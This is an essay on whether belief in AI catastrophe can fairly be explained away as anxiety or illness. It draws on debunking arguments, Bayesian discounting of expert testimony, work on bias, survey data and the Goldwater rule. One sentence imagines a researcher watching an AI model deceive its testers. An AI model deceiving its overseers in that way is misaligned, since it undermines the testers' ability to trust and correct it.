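Finally, people can use the word "Bulverism" to dismiss an opponent without answering them. *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* gives "fake news" as an example of a phrase used this way. Suppose a critic writes three pages on why AI will improve itself only slowly, and ends by calling doomers hysterical. A believer who replies "that's Bulverism" may be right about the last sentence, but still has to answer the rest. The word also doesn't apply when nobody is arguing about AI. If a friend says that you have stopped eating since you started reading about extinction, replying that they haven't refuted instrumental convergence doesn't address their concern.

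## The view that the cause of a belief can weaken the case for it

Suppose you believe that your friend Tom's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. White (2010) points out in *You just believe that because* that this memory is both a cause of your belief and a good reason for it. In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Ward (2010) mentions a driver who hears a clunk and concludes that the car needs servicing. The clunk caused the belief, and a mechanic would accept it as a reason.

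The causes of a belief sometimes matter to the case for it. C. S. Lewis was right that explaining a belief doesn't refute it, but a belief can lose its support without anyone refuting it, and that often happens when people find out where it came from.

The strict rule has a respectable history. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist arrives at an idea, which psychologists and historians study, from how the scientist justifies it. Ward cites a suggestion that this distinction appealed to Reichenbach partly for political reasons, because if facts about a scientist have no bearing on whether a theory is valid, there can be no "Jewish science" or "Aryan science." That is a good reason to be wary of ranking theories by the kind of person who holds them. Ward still concludes that tracing a belief to its origins can be useful even where it is in some sense a fallacy.

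### Why would so many experts worry?

Klement describes a kind of argument that starts from the fact that somebody believes something. Writing in 2002, he imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but not remembering how he learned it. He knows that he doesn't get beliefs like this from a magic eight-ball. The best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or somewhere equally reliable, so it is probably true. It is legitimate for him to reason from the belief's origin to its truth in this way.

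People who believe in AI doom often point out that Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers are worried. They argue that the best explanation for these experts' alarm is that they have noticed something alarming.

Citing the number of worried experts as evidence for AI doom is reasonable, but it makes the experts' psychology relevant. Klement says that a critic can fairly answer this kind of argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. If someone argues that Christianity must be true because so many people have believed it for so long, a critic can fairly suggest that they believed it because of wishful thinking or pressure to conform. Similarly, a critic who replies that the worried experts are anxious people is answering the believer's argument, not committing Bulverism.

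The critic has to show, not just suggest, that anxiety explains the experts' alarm better than a real problem would. Showing this would remove the experts' alarm as a reason to believe in the danger, but it would not be evidence against the danger.

### Losing a reason

A smoke alarm goes off in your building, and you conclude that there is a fire. Then a neighbor tells you that this alarm goes off whenever somebody takes a hot shower. You no longer have much reason to believe there is a fire, but you haven't learned that there isn't one. Philosophers call the neighbor's remark an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes a reason for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Checking every room and finding no fire would give you a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. The neighbor's remark hardly matters if you can also smell smoke.

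Learning what caused a belief can undercut it, but doesn't always. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* illustrates this with a case in which you seem to remember eating a durian for breakfast. In one version, a trusted friend says she watched you eat it. In the other, she says she watched you take a drug that causes memory loss and vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. You learn what caused your memory in both versions, but only the second gives you a reason to stop trusting it.

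Philosophers have proposed several rules for telling which origins of a belief weaken the case for it. Egeland (2022) argues in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* that none of the main rules work. Each of them resembles something people say about belief in AI doom.

**"You would believe something else if you had grown up somewhere else."** Egeland imagines a teenager in a devout Mormon community who realizes that they would have been just as confident in another religion if they had been born elsewhere. This should make the teenager stop and think. But you would have believed that the earth is flat if flat-earthers had raised you, and that is no reason to doubt that it is round. Similarly, a programmer who would never have worried about AI outside San Francisco has a reason to check their belief, but the accident of where they live doesn't undermine it.

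The philosopher Richard Joyce has argued against moral beliefs using the rule that the case for a belief is weaker if we can explain the belief without assuming that it's true. One objection, which Egeland takes from the philosopher Nichols, is that this rule would also count against reasonable beliefs about the future. You may believe that you will go to work at eight tomorrow because you intend to. Your intention explains the belief completely, even if a train strike will keep you at home, and the belief is still reasonable. The objection is especially important for AI, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't have caused anyone to believe in it. If Joyce's rule were right, it would threaten every forecast about AI, including forecasts that there will be no catastrophe.

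**"You would believe it even if it were false."** White's counterexample is a jury that has seen fingerprints, eyewitness reports and DNA evidence. If an elaborate conspiracy had framed the defendant, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and reached the same verdict, but it is still reasonable for them to believe that the defendant is guilty. So a critic can't discredit worry about AI just by imagining that the same people would worry if AI were safe. It matters whether they would worry because the evidence would look the same, or because they weren't paying attention to evidence in the first place.

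**"You could easily have been wrong."** Egeland imagines a girl who asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks deliver them, but surprises herself by telling the truth. The girl could easily have ended up believing the stork story, but she still has good reason to believe what her mother said.

Egeland concludes that there is no special rule for judging a belief by its cause. Finding out whether a belief is justified means looking at what actually moves the person to hold it. That may not be a reason at all, as with wishful thinking or brain damage, or it may be a reason that something else has defeated, as in the smoke alarm example. The person may also have a good reason available but hold the belief because of something else.

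### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because something unconnected to its truth produced it. Philosophers have made such arguments about a remarkable range of subjects, and Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, lists color, free will, mathematics, religion and time among them. Against AI doom belief, the argument would go like this:

1. Fear produced the belief.
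2. Fear of this kind doesn't track the truth about AI. It would be about as strong whether AI was dangerous or safe.
3. The believer has no independent grounds for the belief.
4. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

This is a better argument than the claim that belief in AI doom is merely a symptom. It shows at most that a belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief can still be true. It also applies to one believer at a time, so a critic might be right about one person and wrong about another.

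The best objection to the claim that fear produced the belief is that fear may have started the belief without sustaining it. White says that the memory of Owen's name largely *sustains* the belief that the baby is a boy. Egeland likewise counts all the reasons that move a person, not only the earliest or most embarrassing one. Someone whose worry began with a film may now believe because of the technical papers they have read since. To show that fear is still the main cause of the belief, a critic would want to see the person's p(doom) rise and fall with their mood and barely move when they read a strong counterargument. By contrast, some readers of Valentine's posts calmed down and went on believing.

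A critic who says that fear doesn't track the truth faces the objection that it often does. A hiker who meets a bear is afraid because there is a bear. If a researcher becomes afraid after watching an AI model deceive its testers, the evidence caused the fear. The critic can reply that the claim is only about fear "of this kind," but then has to specify the kind. Klement notes that philosophers have trouble deciding how broadly to describe the process that leads to a belief, and the description affects how reliable the fear seems. "Fear" in general is fairly reliable about bears and cliffs. "Dread at three in the morning about a machine that nobody has built" sounds very unreliable. "Worry among engineers about the thing they work on" includes the worries of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but also many worries that came to nothing and were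 forgotten.

The critic can fairly reply that nobody has experienced superintelligence, so nobody has had the chance to learn which fears about it are accurate. We shouldn't assume that a feeling is a good guide to something so unfamiliar. If someone's belief rests only on dread, this premise is probably true of them.

### Independent grounds

Critics will find it hardest to defend the claim that the believer has no independent grounds, because the argument for catastrophe is public. Anyone can read its five steps, from machines that exceed human ability to machines that resist correction, and look for a mistake. A believer who has done this has grounds that don't depend on fear.

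A critic might reply that the five steps are flawed and so don't count as grounds. That may be right, but a critic who can show it has already answered the case for catastrophe and doesn't need to mention fear. If the critic can't show it, the believer may well have independent grounds, in which case the debunking argument fails.

Egeland distinguishes between whether a particular person holds a belief for good reasons and whether there are good reasons to hold it. Debunking arguments usually address only the first question. Egeland notes that to show there are no good reasons at all, a critic would have to know about much more than the reason that moved one person. For example, a student might panic after watching a video about AI and be unable to explain a single step of the argument. The student's belief may be unjustified, but that doesn't affect whether the belief is justified for a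 roommate who has studied the argument and can defend it. The student can also ask the roommate to explain it.

People who know the argument well may still believe its conclusion out of fear. Someone can learn the five steps to defend a conclusion they were never going to give up. One test is to ask which step they are least sure of, and how much their p(doom) would fall if that step were wrong. If the answer is "not at all," the argument probably isn't what convinced them. Even then, other people could find the argument convincing for good reasons.

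Fear can also affect how well people check an argument. Klement imagines finishing a long proof of a surprising theorem. He trusts it partly because he is usually right when he accepts a proof. But if he accepted this one under great stress or time pressure, he can't rely on his usual record. Similarly, a terrified person who finds no mistake in the case for catastrophe has less reason to trust their checking than a calm person would.

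The remedy is to ask someone else to check the argument, which is possible because it is public. A mathematician can give a proof to a colleague or a computer to check. The case for AI catastrophe is less clear-cut than a proof, but calm people can still examine it, and many have.

Other people can't check a p(doom) in the same way, because it depends so much on judgment. If fear affects someone's judgment, it may have little effect on their reasons for thinking that a catastrophe is possible but a large effect on their reasons for putting the probability at 40 percent instead of 4. A debunking argument is therefore stronger against a particular number than against the general worry, especially when the person can't explain how they arrived at the number.

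### Discounting a witness

An expert's state of mind matters much more to people who rely on testimony, and some simple arithmetic shows how much.

A hypothetical reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk from AI is high. (This differs from the reader's p(doom), since even a high risk might not end in catastrophe.) An expert then says the risk is alarming. This expert would be alarmed 80 percent of the time if the risk were high, and 20 percent of the time if it were low.

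In 100 situations like this one, the risk would be high in 10, and the expert would be alarmed in 8 of those. The risk would be low in the other 90, and the expert would be alarmed in 18 of those. The risk would therefore be high in 8 of the 26 situations where the expert is alarmed, or about 31 percent. Hearing the alarm should roughly triple the reader's estimate from 10 percent.

Now suppose the reader learns that the expert is a nervous person who would be alarmed half the time even if the risk were low. The expert would then raise 45 false alarms instead of 18, and the reader's estimate should be 8 out of 53, or about 15 percent. If the expert is so nervous that they would be alarmed 80 percent of the time whether the risk was high or low, they would raise 72 false alarms, and the estimate should be 8 out of 80, the 10 percent the reader started with.

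| Chance of alarm if the risk is high | Chance of alarm if the risk is low | Reader's estimate after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | About 31% |
| 80% | 50% | About 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI experts raise false alarms about superintelligence. But they show that discounting testimony takes away some or all of the support it gave, and never brings the estimate below where it was before the expert spoke. A smoke alarm that goes off all the time is useless, but it isn't evidence that the building is safe. The expert's alarm could lower the estimate below 10 percent only if the expert were more likely to be alarmed when the risk was low than when it was high, and being nervous doesn't have that effect.

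The effect of discounting the expert also depends on where the reader's starting estimate came from. If the 10 percent was already based partly on what this expert said last year, discounting the expert should lower it.

The same arithmetic applies to optimists. Suppose an expert would be reassuring 80 percent of the time if the risk were low and 20 percent of the time if it were high. Hearing this expert say that everything will be fine should lower the reader's estimate from 10 percent to about 3 percent. If the reader then learns that the expert is so cheerful that they would be reassuring 80 percent of the time in either case, the estimate should return to 10 percent. To be consistent, anyone who discounts frightened experts for their temperament should be prepared to become more worried after learning that a reassuring expert is optimistic by temperament.

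An anxious expert's lack of worry about AI can be especially reassuring. Suppose an expert with lifelong anxiety would be alarmed 95 percent of the time if the risk were high and 50 percent of the time if it were low. If that expert is calm, the reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is high should fall to about 1 percent, which is lower than it would be if an even-tempered expert were calm.

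With the original figures, a second alarmed expert would raise the estimate from 31 percent to 64 percent, but only if the two reached their views independently.

A group of experts can be unrepresentative even if none of them is biased. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) gives the example of a wise juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who support their side. Similarly, a television producer who wants a frightening documentary about AI can always find a few frightened experts, whether the risk is high or low. The audience should discount the experts' testimony because of how the producer chose them, even if they are all levelheaded.

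### Deciding that someone else is biased

In practice, it is hard to know whether an expert's false alarm rate is 20 percent or 50 percent. The person deciding usually already has an opinion about AI, which makes it tempting to choose the figure that supports it. Ballantyne's paper discusses this temptation, though not in relation to AI. He asks when we are entitled to call people biased because they disagree with us, and concludes that we are entitled to do so less often than we would like.

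One bad way to attribute a belief to bias is to reason backward from our own view. A critic might reason that AI is safe, so Hinton is wrong, and that because he is intelligent and well informed, his mistake must come from bias. Ballantyne objects that anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent, however expert, and would never need to change their mind. The same objection applies to a believer in AI catastrophe who concludes that Yann LeCun must be in denial.

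Inferring bias is more reasonable when someone rejects overwhelming evidence. Ballantyne borrows the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose members have seen the photographs from space. But neither side of the debate about superintelligence has evidence that strong.

Another way is to assume that we are unbiased ourselves, so any bias must be on the other side. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admitted to doing something like this, and to sounding "like a bit of a jerk" when he did. Ballantyne rather admires his honesty, because most people think this way without saying so. The assumption is unreliable because we see bias much more readily in other people than in ourselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. We judge other people's bias by what they do, but we judge our own by looking inward, where we find no sign of it and remember how hard we tried to be fair. Biases mostly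 operate outside our awareness, so we learn very little about them this way.

We also tend to assume that we see the world as it is, so anyone who has the same facts and disagrees must be biased. In one experiment Ballantyne cites, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than supporters did. We also think too well of ourselves in general. In a classic study, 94 percent of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

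Ballantyne compares this to flying at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgment while she still feels clearheaded. The physiologist J. S. Haldane studied the effect by pumping air out of a steel chamber with volunteers inside. In one test, onlookers saw that the two people inside had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they let some air back in. One of the two, who had been taking notes, wrote indignantly that "some bastard has turned tap." A pilot who might be short of oxygen needs an oxygen detector, because she can't settle the matter by thinking carefully.

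People on both sides of the argument about AI could use something similar. A frightened person feels that they see the situation clearly, and so does a calm person who finds the whole thing silly. The calm person isn't necessarily right just because calm is healthy. Ballantyne cites research from the 1980s suggesting that mentally healthy people have flattering illusions about themselves, while people with major depression tend to judge themselves more accurately. Psychologists have argued about that finding ever since, and it has nothing to do with AI.

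### Aksel's father

The best way to show that someone is biased is to point to something known to bias people. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You are at a contest for high school musicians, and you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite. Then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight, and your reason doesn't depend on your own opinion of how the two played.

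Critics who bring up a researcher's anxiety are trying to do the same thing. But the contest is an easy case, because you know that the man is Aksel's father and that fathers tend to overrate their children, and you have no reason to think that he has corrected for it.

With AI, a critic often doesn't know that the researcher is anxious. People tend to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. In Ballantyne's example, we assume that a cyclist who crashes is reckless, when he may just have been late for an appointment. Likewise, someone who writes a desperate post about AI at two in the morning may be an anxious person, or a normally cheerful person who has just read something alarming at work.

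The critic also has to know how much anxiety distorts a judgment like this one, but people's informal theories about bias are often wrong. Ballantyne cites experiments in which people overestimated how biased others were.

The critic should also ask whether they have the same bias, or an equal and opposite one. Ballantyne warns that this strategy can otherwise "explode in our hands." A critic who says that fear has distorted believers' judgment should consider whether denial has distorted their own. Believers who accuse skeptics of denial should consider just as seriously whether they are biased by fear.

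Correcting for our own biases is harder than it sounds. Psychologists recommend arguing against our own first judgment, but Ballantyne reports that people who work hard at this sometimes end up more convinced that they were right. He prefers the approach of journal editors and college deans, who let someone else decide when they have a conflict of interest. Everyone has a stake in whether AI will kill them, but someone could still remove the names from a set of arguments about AI and ask people without strong views to rate the arguments.

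Ballantyne's main conclusion is that if we can't dismiss our opponents as biased as often as we thought, we should be less confident in our controversial views. On this view, a skeptic with no independent reason to discount Hinton should take AI risk somewhat more seriously, and a believer with no independent reason to discount LeCun should take it somewhat less seriously.

Finally, critics tend not to look for anything that might cancel out a bias. In Ballantyne's version of Christensen's example, Aksel's father judges music contests for a living and has trained himself not to favor his own students, so you have much less reason to ignore him. Some people who worry about AI have likewise known for years that they are worriers, and allow for it. Suppose a researcher would instinctively put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, but lowers it to 10 percent because she knows she is anxious.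 A critic who learns of her anxiety and halves her figure again, to 5 percent, has corrected for the same anxiety twice.

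## What the evidence says about distress and belief in AI catastrophe

A critic who wants to discount a worried expert's testimony needs to know how much anxiety inflates people's estimates of the danger from AI. Psychologists have collected some relevant data, but much less than the critics' confidence suggests.

To explain belief in AI doom by distress, a critic needs evidence for four claims:

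1. Anxious, depressed or paranoid people believe in AI doom more often than other people do.
2. The difference is large enough to account for much of the disagreement about AI.
3. The distress comes first and changes what people believe.
4. All of this is true of the researchers who make the case for catastrophe, as well as of the general public.

### What the surveys ask

Critics could most easily cite *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. They surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. People who scored higher on loneliness or on neuroticism (a tendency toward worry, low mood and other negative emotions) had a less favorable view of AI's large-scale impact. People who were agreeable, socially confident or comfortable with technology had a more favorable view.

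Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether people had a mental health diagnosis, but their abstract doesn't list a diagnosis among the traits that went with people's views of AI. Neuroticism and loneliness are not disorders, so the main findings concern temperament and social life more than illness.

Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, quotes two of the statements that Guingrich and Graziano used to measure p(doom): "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world." Most people disagreed with them. But both statements begin with "I worry," and neither requires a probability estimate. Neurotic people worry about a lot of things, so they are more likely to agree with any statement that begins that way. Someone who calmly puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent might truthfully disagree with both.

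*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that used a better question. The researchers asked the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct, how likely they thought it was that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." They asked before and after the event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk and about 35 minutes of conversation. If the researchers had added an anxiety questionnaire, they could have compared anxious and calm people's estimates and seen whether the same argument changed both groups' estimates equally.

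Scales that measure "AI anxiety" are even less suitable. A high score means that AI makes someone anxious, and a translator who is losing clients to ChatGPT could get one without ever having thought about extinction. Krägeloh and three colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing questionnaires and object to one that includes the statement "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence," because it may express anxiety more than an attitude. Another questionnaire they describe has only five items and combines fear of job losses with fear that AI will destroy humankind in a single score.

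### How much a correlation explains

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (perfectly). Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. With a correlation of 0.2, which is fairly typical of research on distress and attitudes to AI, 4 percent of the variation in attitudes goes with variation in distress.

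Suppose neuroticism and p(doom) had a correlation of 0.2, and p(doom) averaged 15 percent with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's estimates vary) of 20 percentage points. Someone more neurotic than about five people in six would, on average, have a p(doom) of 19 percent instead of 15. If everybody were equally neurotic, people's estimates would still vary almost as much, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points instead of 20.

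That may understate the critics' case a little. Short questionnaires measure personality imprecisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are, and Guingrich and Graziano's personality test had only two items for each trait. If both measures were moderately unreliable, an observed correlation of 0.2 might reflect a true one of about 0.29, which would still account for only 8 percent of the variation.

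Krägeloh and colleagues' own survey gives actual figures. In January 2024 they asked 604 US adults about AI and about symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress over the past week. They scored positive and negative attitudes to AI separately, and tried to avoid emotional wording. The first two rows of this table show the correlations they found:

| Attitude to AI | Depression | Anxiety | Stress |
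|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Positive | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Negative, allowing for age | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Positive, allowing for age | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

More distressed people had both more negative and more positive attitudes to AI. In the raw figures, anxiety correlates more strongly with positive attitudes than with negative ones. But younger people in the survey were both more distressed and keener on AI, which distorts the comparison. The last two rows correct for this, using the correlations with age that Krägeloh and colleagues published. After the correction, depression and stress correlate more strongly with negative attitudes than with positive ones, while anxiety correlates about equally with both.

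Krägeloh and colleagues suggest that distressed people may be more alert to both the promise and the danger of a new technology, while calm people may not feel strongly about it either way. A more mundane explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would raise their scores for distress and for both attitudes.

Either way, the links are weak, and the attitudes are mostly not about extinction. The negative scale includes "I am concerned that AI will harm humanity and society," but it also has items about privacy, misinformation and whether people will spend less time with each other.

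Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), however, found no statistically significant link between neuroticism and attitudes to AI. In *Attitudes towards AI*, they had predicted that neurotic people would view AI more negatively, but among 298 US adults the correlation between neuroticism and a favorable attitude was only −0.07. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to slightly above zero, which is compatible with a small effect of neuroticism but not a large one.

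Stein and colleagues found that people prone to believing conspiracy theories had a less favorable attitude to AI, with a correlation of −0.22. This is some of the better evidence for the claim in *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* that paranoid people are drawn to AI doom. But conspiracy belief accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in attitudes, and all eleven traits and demographic factors they examined, including age and agreeableness, together explained 14 percent. The conspiracy questionnaire also includes the statement that many important things happen that the public never hears about, which a sane person could believe about AI companies.

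The findings on personality also conflict. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, whereas earlier research found that introverts were more positive about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies and teaches reasoning, studied who worries about AI and could explain only 8 percent of the variation in concern. Being a woman and being spiritual made a modest difference, and political views made no significant difference. People's biggest worries were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

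### Believing that the end is near

A larger study looked at belief in the end of the world from any cause. Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, according to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They then gave it to 1,409 US adults, having registered their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. It covers five questions:

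- How soon will the world end?
- Will humans cause it?
- Will God or another supernatural force cause it?
- How much influence does the person have over it?
- Will it be a good or a bad thing?

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nearly one in three people expected the world to end within their lifetime. The team sought out Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the sample may not match the country as a whole.

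Billet's team then asked each person about one type of global risk, such as economic collapse, nuclear war or unregulated AI. People who thought the end was close considered the risk more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risk more seriously. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained when the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

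The result about neuroticism means only that neuroticism doesn't explain why people who expect the end respond to risks as they do. It leaves open whether neuroticism makes people more likely to expect the end, so a critic could accept all of Billet's findings and still think that it does.

The study is stronger evidence against the idea that believers all share one state of mind. Some expected a divine plan to lead to something better, and others expected people to destroy everything. Nonreligious people were less likely than religious people to think the end was close, and they didn't see it as good.

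Billet told the broadcaster DW that "these beliefs help us cope with an uncertain world." He was describing people who think they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow it. Such a belief may relieve their distress, and it could do the same for someone who expects to help build a friendly superintelligence, but this explanation is a poor fit for someone who expects everyone to die.

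In UBC's announcement of the study, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that such beliefs affect how people confront real dangers "whether or not any particular apocalyptic narrative is accurate." His team studied the effects of these beliefs and took no position on whether any of them is true.

### Which comes first?

People in the surveys that measured distress answered all the questions at one time, so their answers can't show whether anxiety leads to worry about AI, worry about AI leads to anxiety, or something else causes both. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because all three would produce the same correlation.

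In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 US adults about the singularity. They measured fear of it separately from how bad people expected its consequences to be, which most researchers haven't done. The two measures had a correlation of 0.51, so they shared about a quarter of their variation. Many people who expected bad consequences weren't especially afraid, and many who were afraid didn't expect especially bad consequences. Researchers sometimes fit causal models to correlations like this one, which can make them look like evidence of causation.

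Coelho and colleagues assumed in their model, before they looked at the data, that fear influences the consequences people expect and that these influence their attitude to AI. Expecting bad consequences might instead make people afraid, and a single survey can't rule this out. People who were more afraid had a less favorable attitude to AI, with a correlation of −0.30, but the estimated effect of fear was positive once the model took account of their other feelings about the singularity. Fear and these other feelings overlapped so much that it is hard to separate their effects.

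As part of their survey, Guingrich and Graziano ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned some people to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the questions. The experiment can show how that conversation affects people's opinions of AI, but not how neuroticism affects them, because researchers can't randomly assign neuroticism.

### Experiments on mood

Researchers can change people's moods for a few minutes and test how this affects their judgments of risk. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read a short, newspaper-style account of someone's death and then estimate how often people die from various causes. The sad story raised their estimates about as much for unrelated causes as for similar ones, so reading about a fatal fire could make cancer seem more common. Reading a happy story instead lowered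 the estimates.

This is good evidence that a bad mood can make the world seem more dangerous. People can't learn anything about how many people die of cancer from reading about one fire, so their estimates must have changed because of how they felt.

The kind of bad mood also matters. Lerner and Keltner (2001) found in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* that fearful people judged risks pessimistically, while angry people judged them optimistically, much as happy people do. This held both for people who were fearful or angry by temperament and for people who were made to feel that way by writing about things that frightened or angered them. Their explanation is that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, whereas anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. After the September 11 attacks, Lerner and other colleagues ran a similar experiment on 973 Americans and found the same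 pattern in judgments about terrorism.

"Negative emotion" is too broad a category for this debate, because anxiety and anger may have opposite effects on how likely a disaster seems. The Gallup poll that found more young Americans "anxious or angry" about AI combined the two. Activists furious with AI companies and critics furious with doomers might both underestimate the chance of extinction.

These experiments support the third claim on the critics' list, that distress can change what people believe. But the moods lasted only a few minutes, and the dangers were mostly familiar. Someone who has thought about AI for ten years may be harder to sway than a volunteer who has never tried to estimate deaths from cancer. They may also be easier to sway, because no statistics exist to correct them. A researcher could test this by giving AI experts a sad, happy or neutral story on an unrelated subject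 and then asking for their p(doom). If the sad story raised the average only from 10 percent to 11, critics could drop the argument about mood, but a rise to 30 percent would be a serious problem for believers.

### Are depressed people more realistic?

Even if low mood raises people's estimates of danger, cheerful people's estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Research that Ballantyne cites suggests that depressed people judge some things more accurately than others do. If so, depression may be a reason to trust a person's estimate of danger, though the critics treat it as a reason for doubt.

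The idea comes mainly from Alloy and Abramson's *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979). Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a green light came on, and then estimated how much control they had over it. When the light came on often or won them money, students who weren't depressed tended to overestimate their control. Depressed students' estimates were more accurate. The finding became famous as "depressive realism."

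The finding that depressed people judge their control more accurately hasn't held up well. *Depressive Realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies and found only a very small difference on average between depressed and non-depressed people. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev and colleagues, 2022) repeated the button experiment with an online sample and a group of college students. Depression made little difference among the students. In the online sample, people who were more depressed overestimated their control more, the opposite of the original finding.

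Believers in AI doom therefore can't claim that gloom gives them special insight. The failed replication doesn't offer critics much support either, since it doesn't show that depressed people exaggerate dangers. Judging whether you control a green light is also very different from judging the risk from a superintelligence.

### Too many people to be ill

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (cited in Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

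That is far too many people for a disorder to explain. The US National Institute of Mental Health estimates that about 19 percent of American adults have an anxiety disorder in a given year. Even if all of them were among the 73 percent who are concerned, about three-quarters of that group would not have an anxiety disorder. The more serious conditions that critics mention, such as schizophrenia, are much rarer and could account for very few of the rest.

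But people can be concerned about something without thinking it is likely. They insure their houses against fire without expecting one, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sensibly tell a pollster that they were very concerned. The poll therefore doesn't measure how many Americans have a high p(doom).

Even a numerical p(doom) can mean different things to different people. Axios notes that people in AI labs can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But almost nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. If a poll asked the public for a number, respondents might therefore mean something different by it than a researcher would.

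The argument from large numbers also works only against the claim that believers are *ill*. Everyone has some degree of neuroticism and negativity bias, and everyone sees the news, so ordinary psychology could exaggerate a fear that most of the country shares. A critic can also narrow the claim and say that the concerned majority is fine but that people who think extinction is more likely than not are disturbed. This might be true, but showing it would require comparing the mental health of the two groups, and the national poll can't do that.

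### The researchers themselves

Concern about catastrophe is common among experts too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Because the researchers gave probabilities, their answers come much closer to measuring p(doom) than the Quinnipiac poll does. Those who replied may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't, but the belief is clearly not limited to a few eccentrics.

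Future engineers disagree just as widely. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) surveyed 664 engineering students about their own p(doom), on a scale from no chance to certain catastrophe, and found a striking split. Students with low and high estimates differed in socioeconomic status, but not significantly in gender, department or type of degree. The survey's definition of p(doom) mentioned only "catastrophic outcomes," so some students may have been thinking of mass unemployment.

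There is very little data on the mental health of AI researchers who believe in doom. Most of it is anecdotal, such as Valentine's recollections of his years at CFAR and Igor Ivanov's account of his psychotherapy clients who work on AI safety. People in therapy are more likely than their colleagues to be distressed, whatever they work on. Nobody can tell from these accounts whether believers are more anxious than other researchers, let alone whether anxiety led them to the belief.

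A survey of anxiety among young AI safety researchers would need the right comparison group. In a 2018 study of 2,279 graduate students, mostly doctoral students from many fields, Evans and colleagues found that 41 percent had moderate to severe anxiety, compared with about 6 percent of the general population. The students had volunteered to take part, so the true figure may be lower. But if 40 percent of young AI safety researchers were anxious, the reason might only be that many of them are in graduate school, and not that anxious people are drawn to belief in catastrophe. A better comparison group would be people of the same age doing equally insecure research on a harmless topic, such as getting computers to recognize birds.

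## When a mental-health remark is fair and when it avoids the argument

Even a good survey of anxiety among AI researchers couldn't show whether a particular researcher is ill. Since 1973, American psychiatrists have had a rule about remarks on a particular person's mental health, which they adopted because of an embarrassing election.

### The Goldwater rule

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. According to Psychiatric News' *Electoral History Lesson*, 2,417 replied: 571 said they didn't know enough about Goldwater to answer, 657 said he was fit, and 1,189 said he wasn't. Those who called him unfit were about half of the psychiatrists who replied, but less than a tenth of those asked.

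The replies were confident even though they came from people who had never met Goldwater. Levin (2016), in *Goldwater Rule's Origins Based on Long-Ago Controversy*, quotes one respondent who inferred from Goldwater's published statements that he was "basically a paranoid schizophrenic," and another who compared him to Hitler, Castro and Stalin. Some also explained the psychology of his supporters. Levin thinks many were probably expressing their political opinions in psychiatric language, and notes that many asked the magazine not to print their names.

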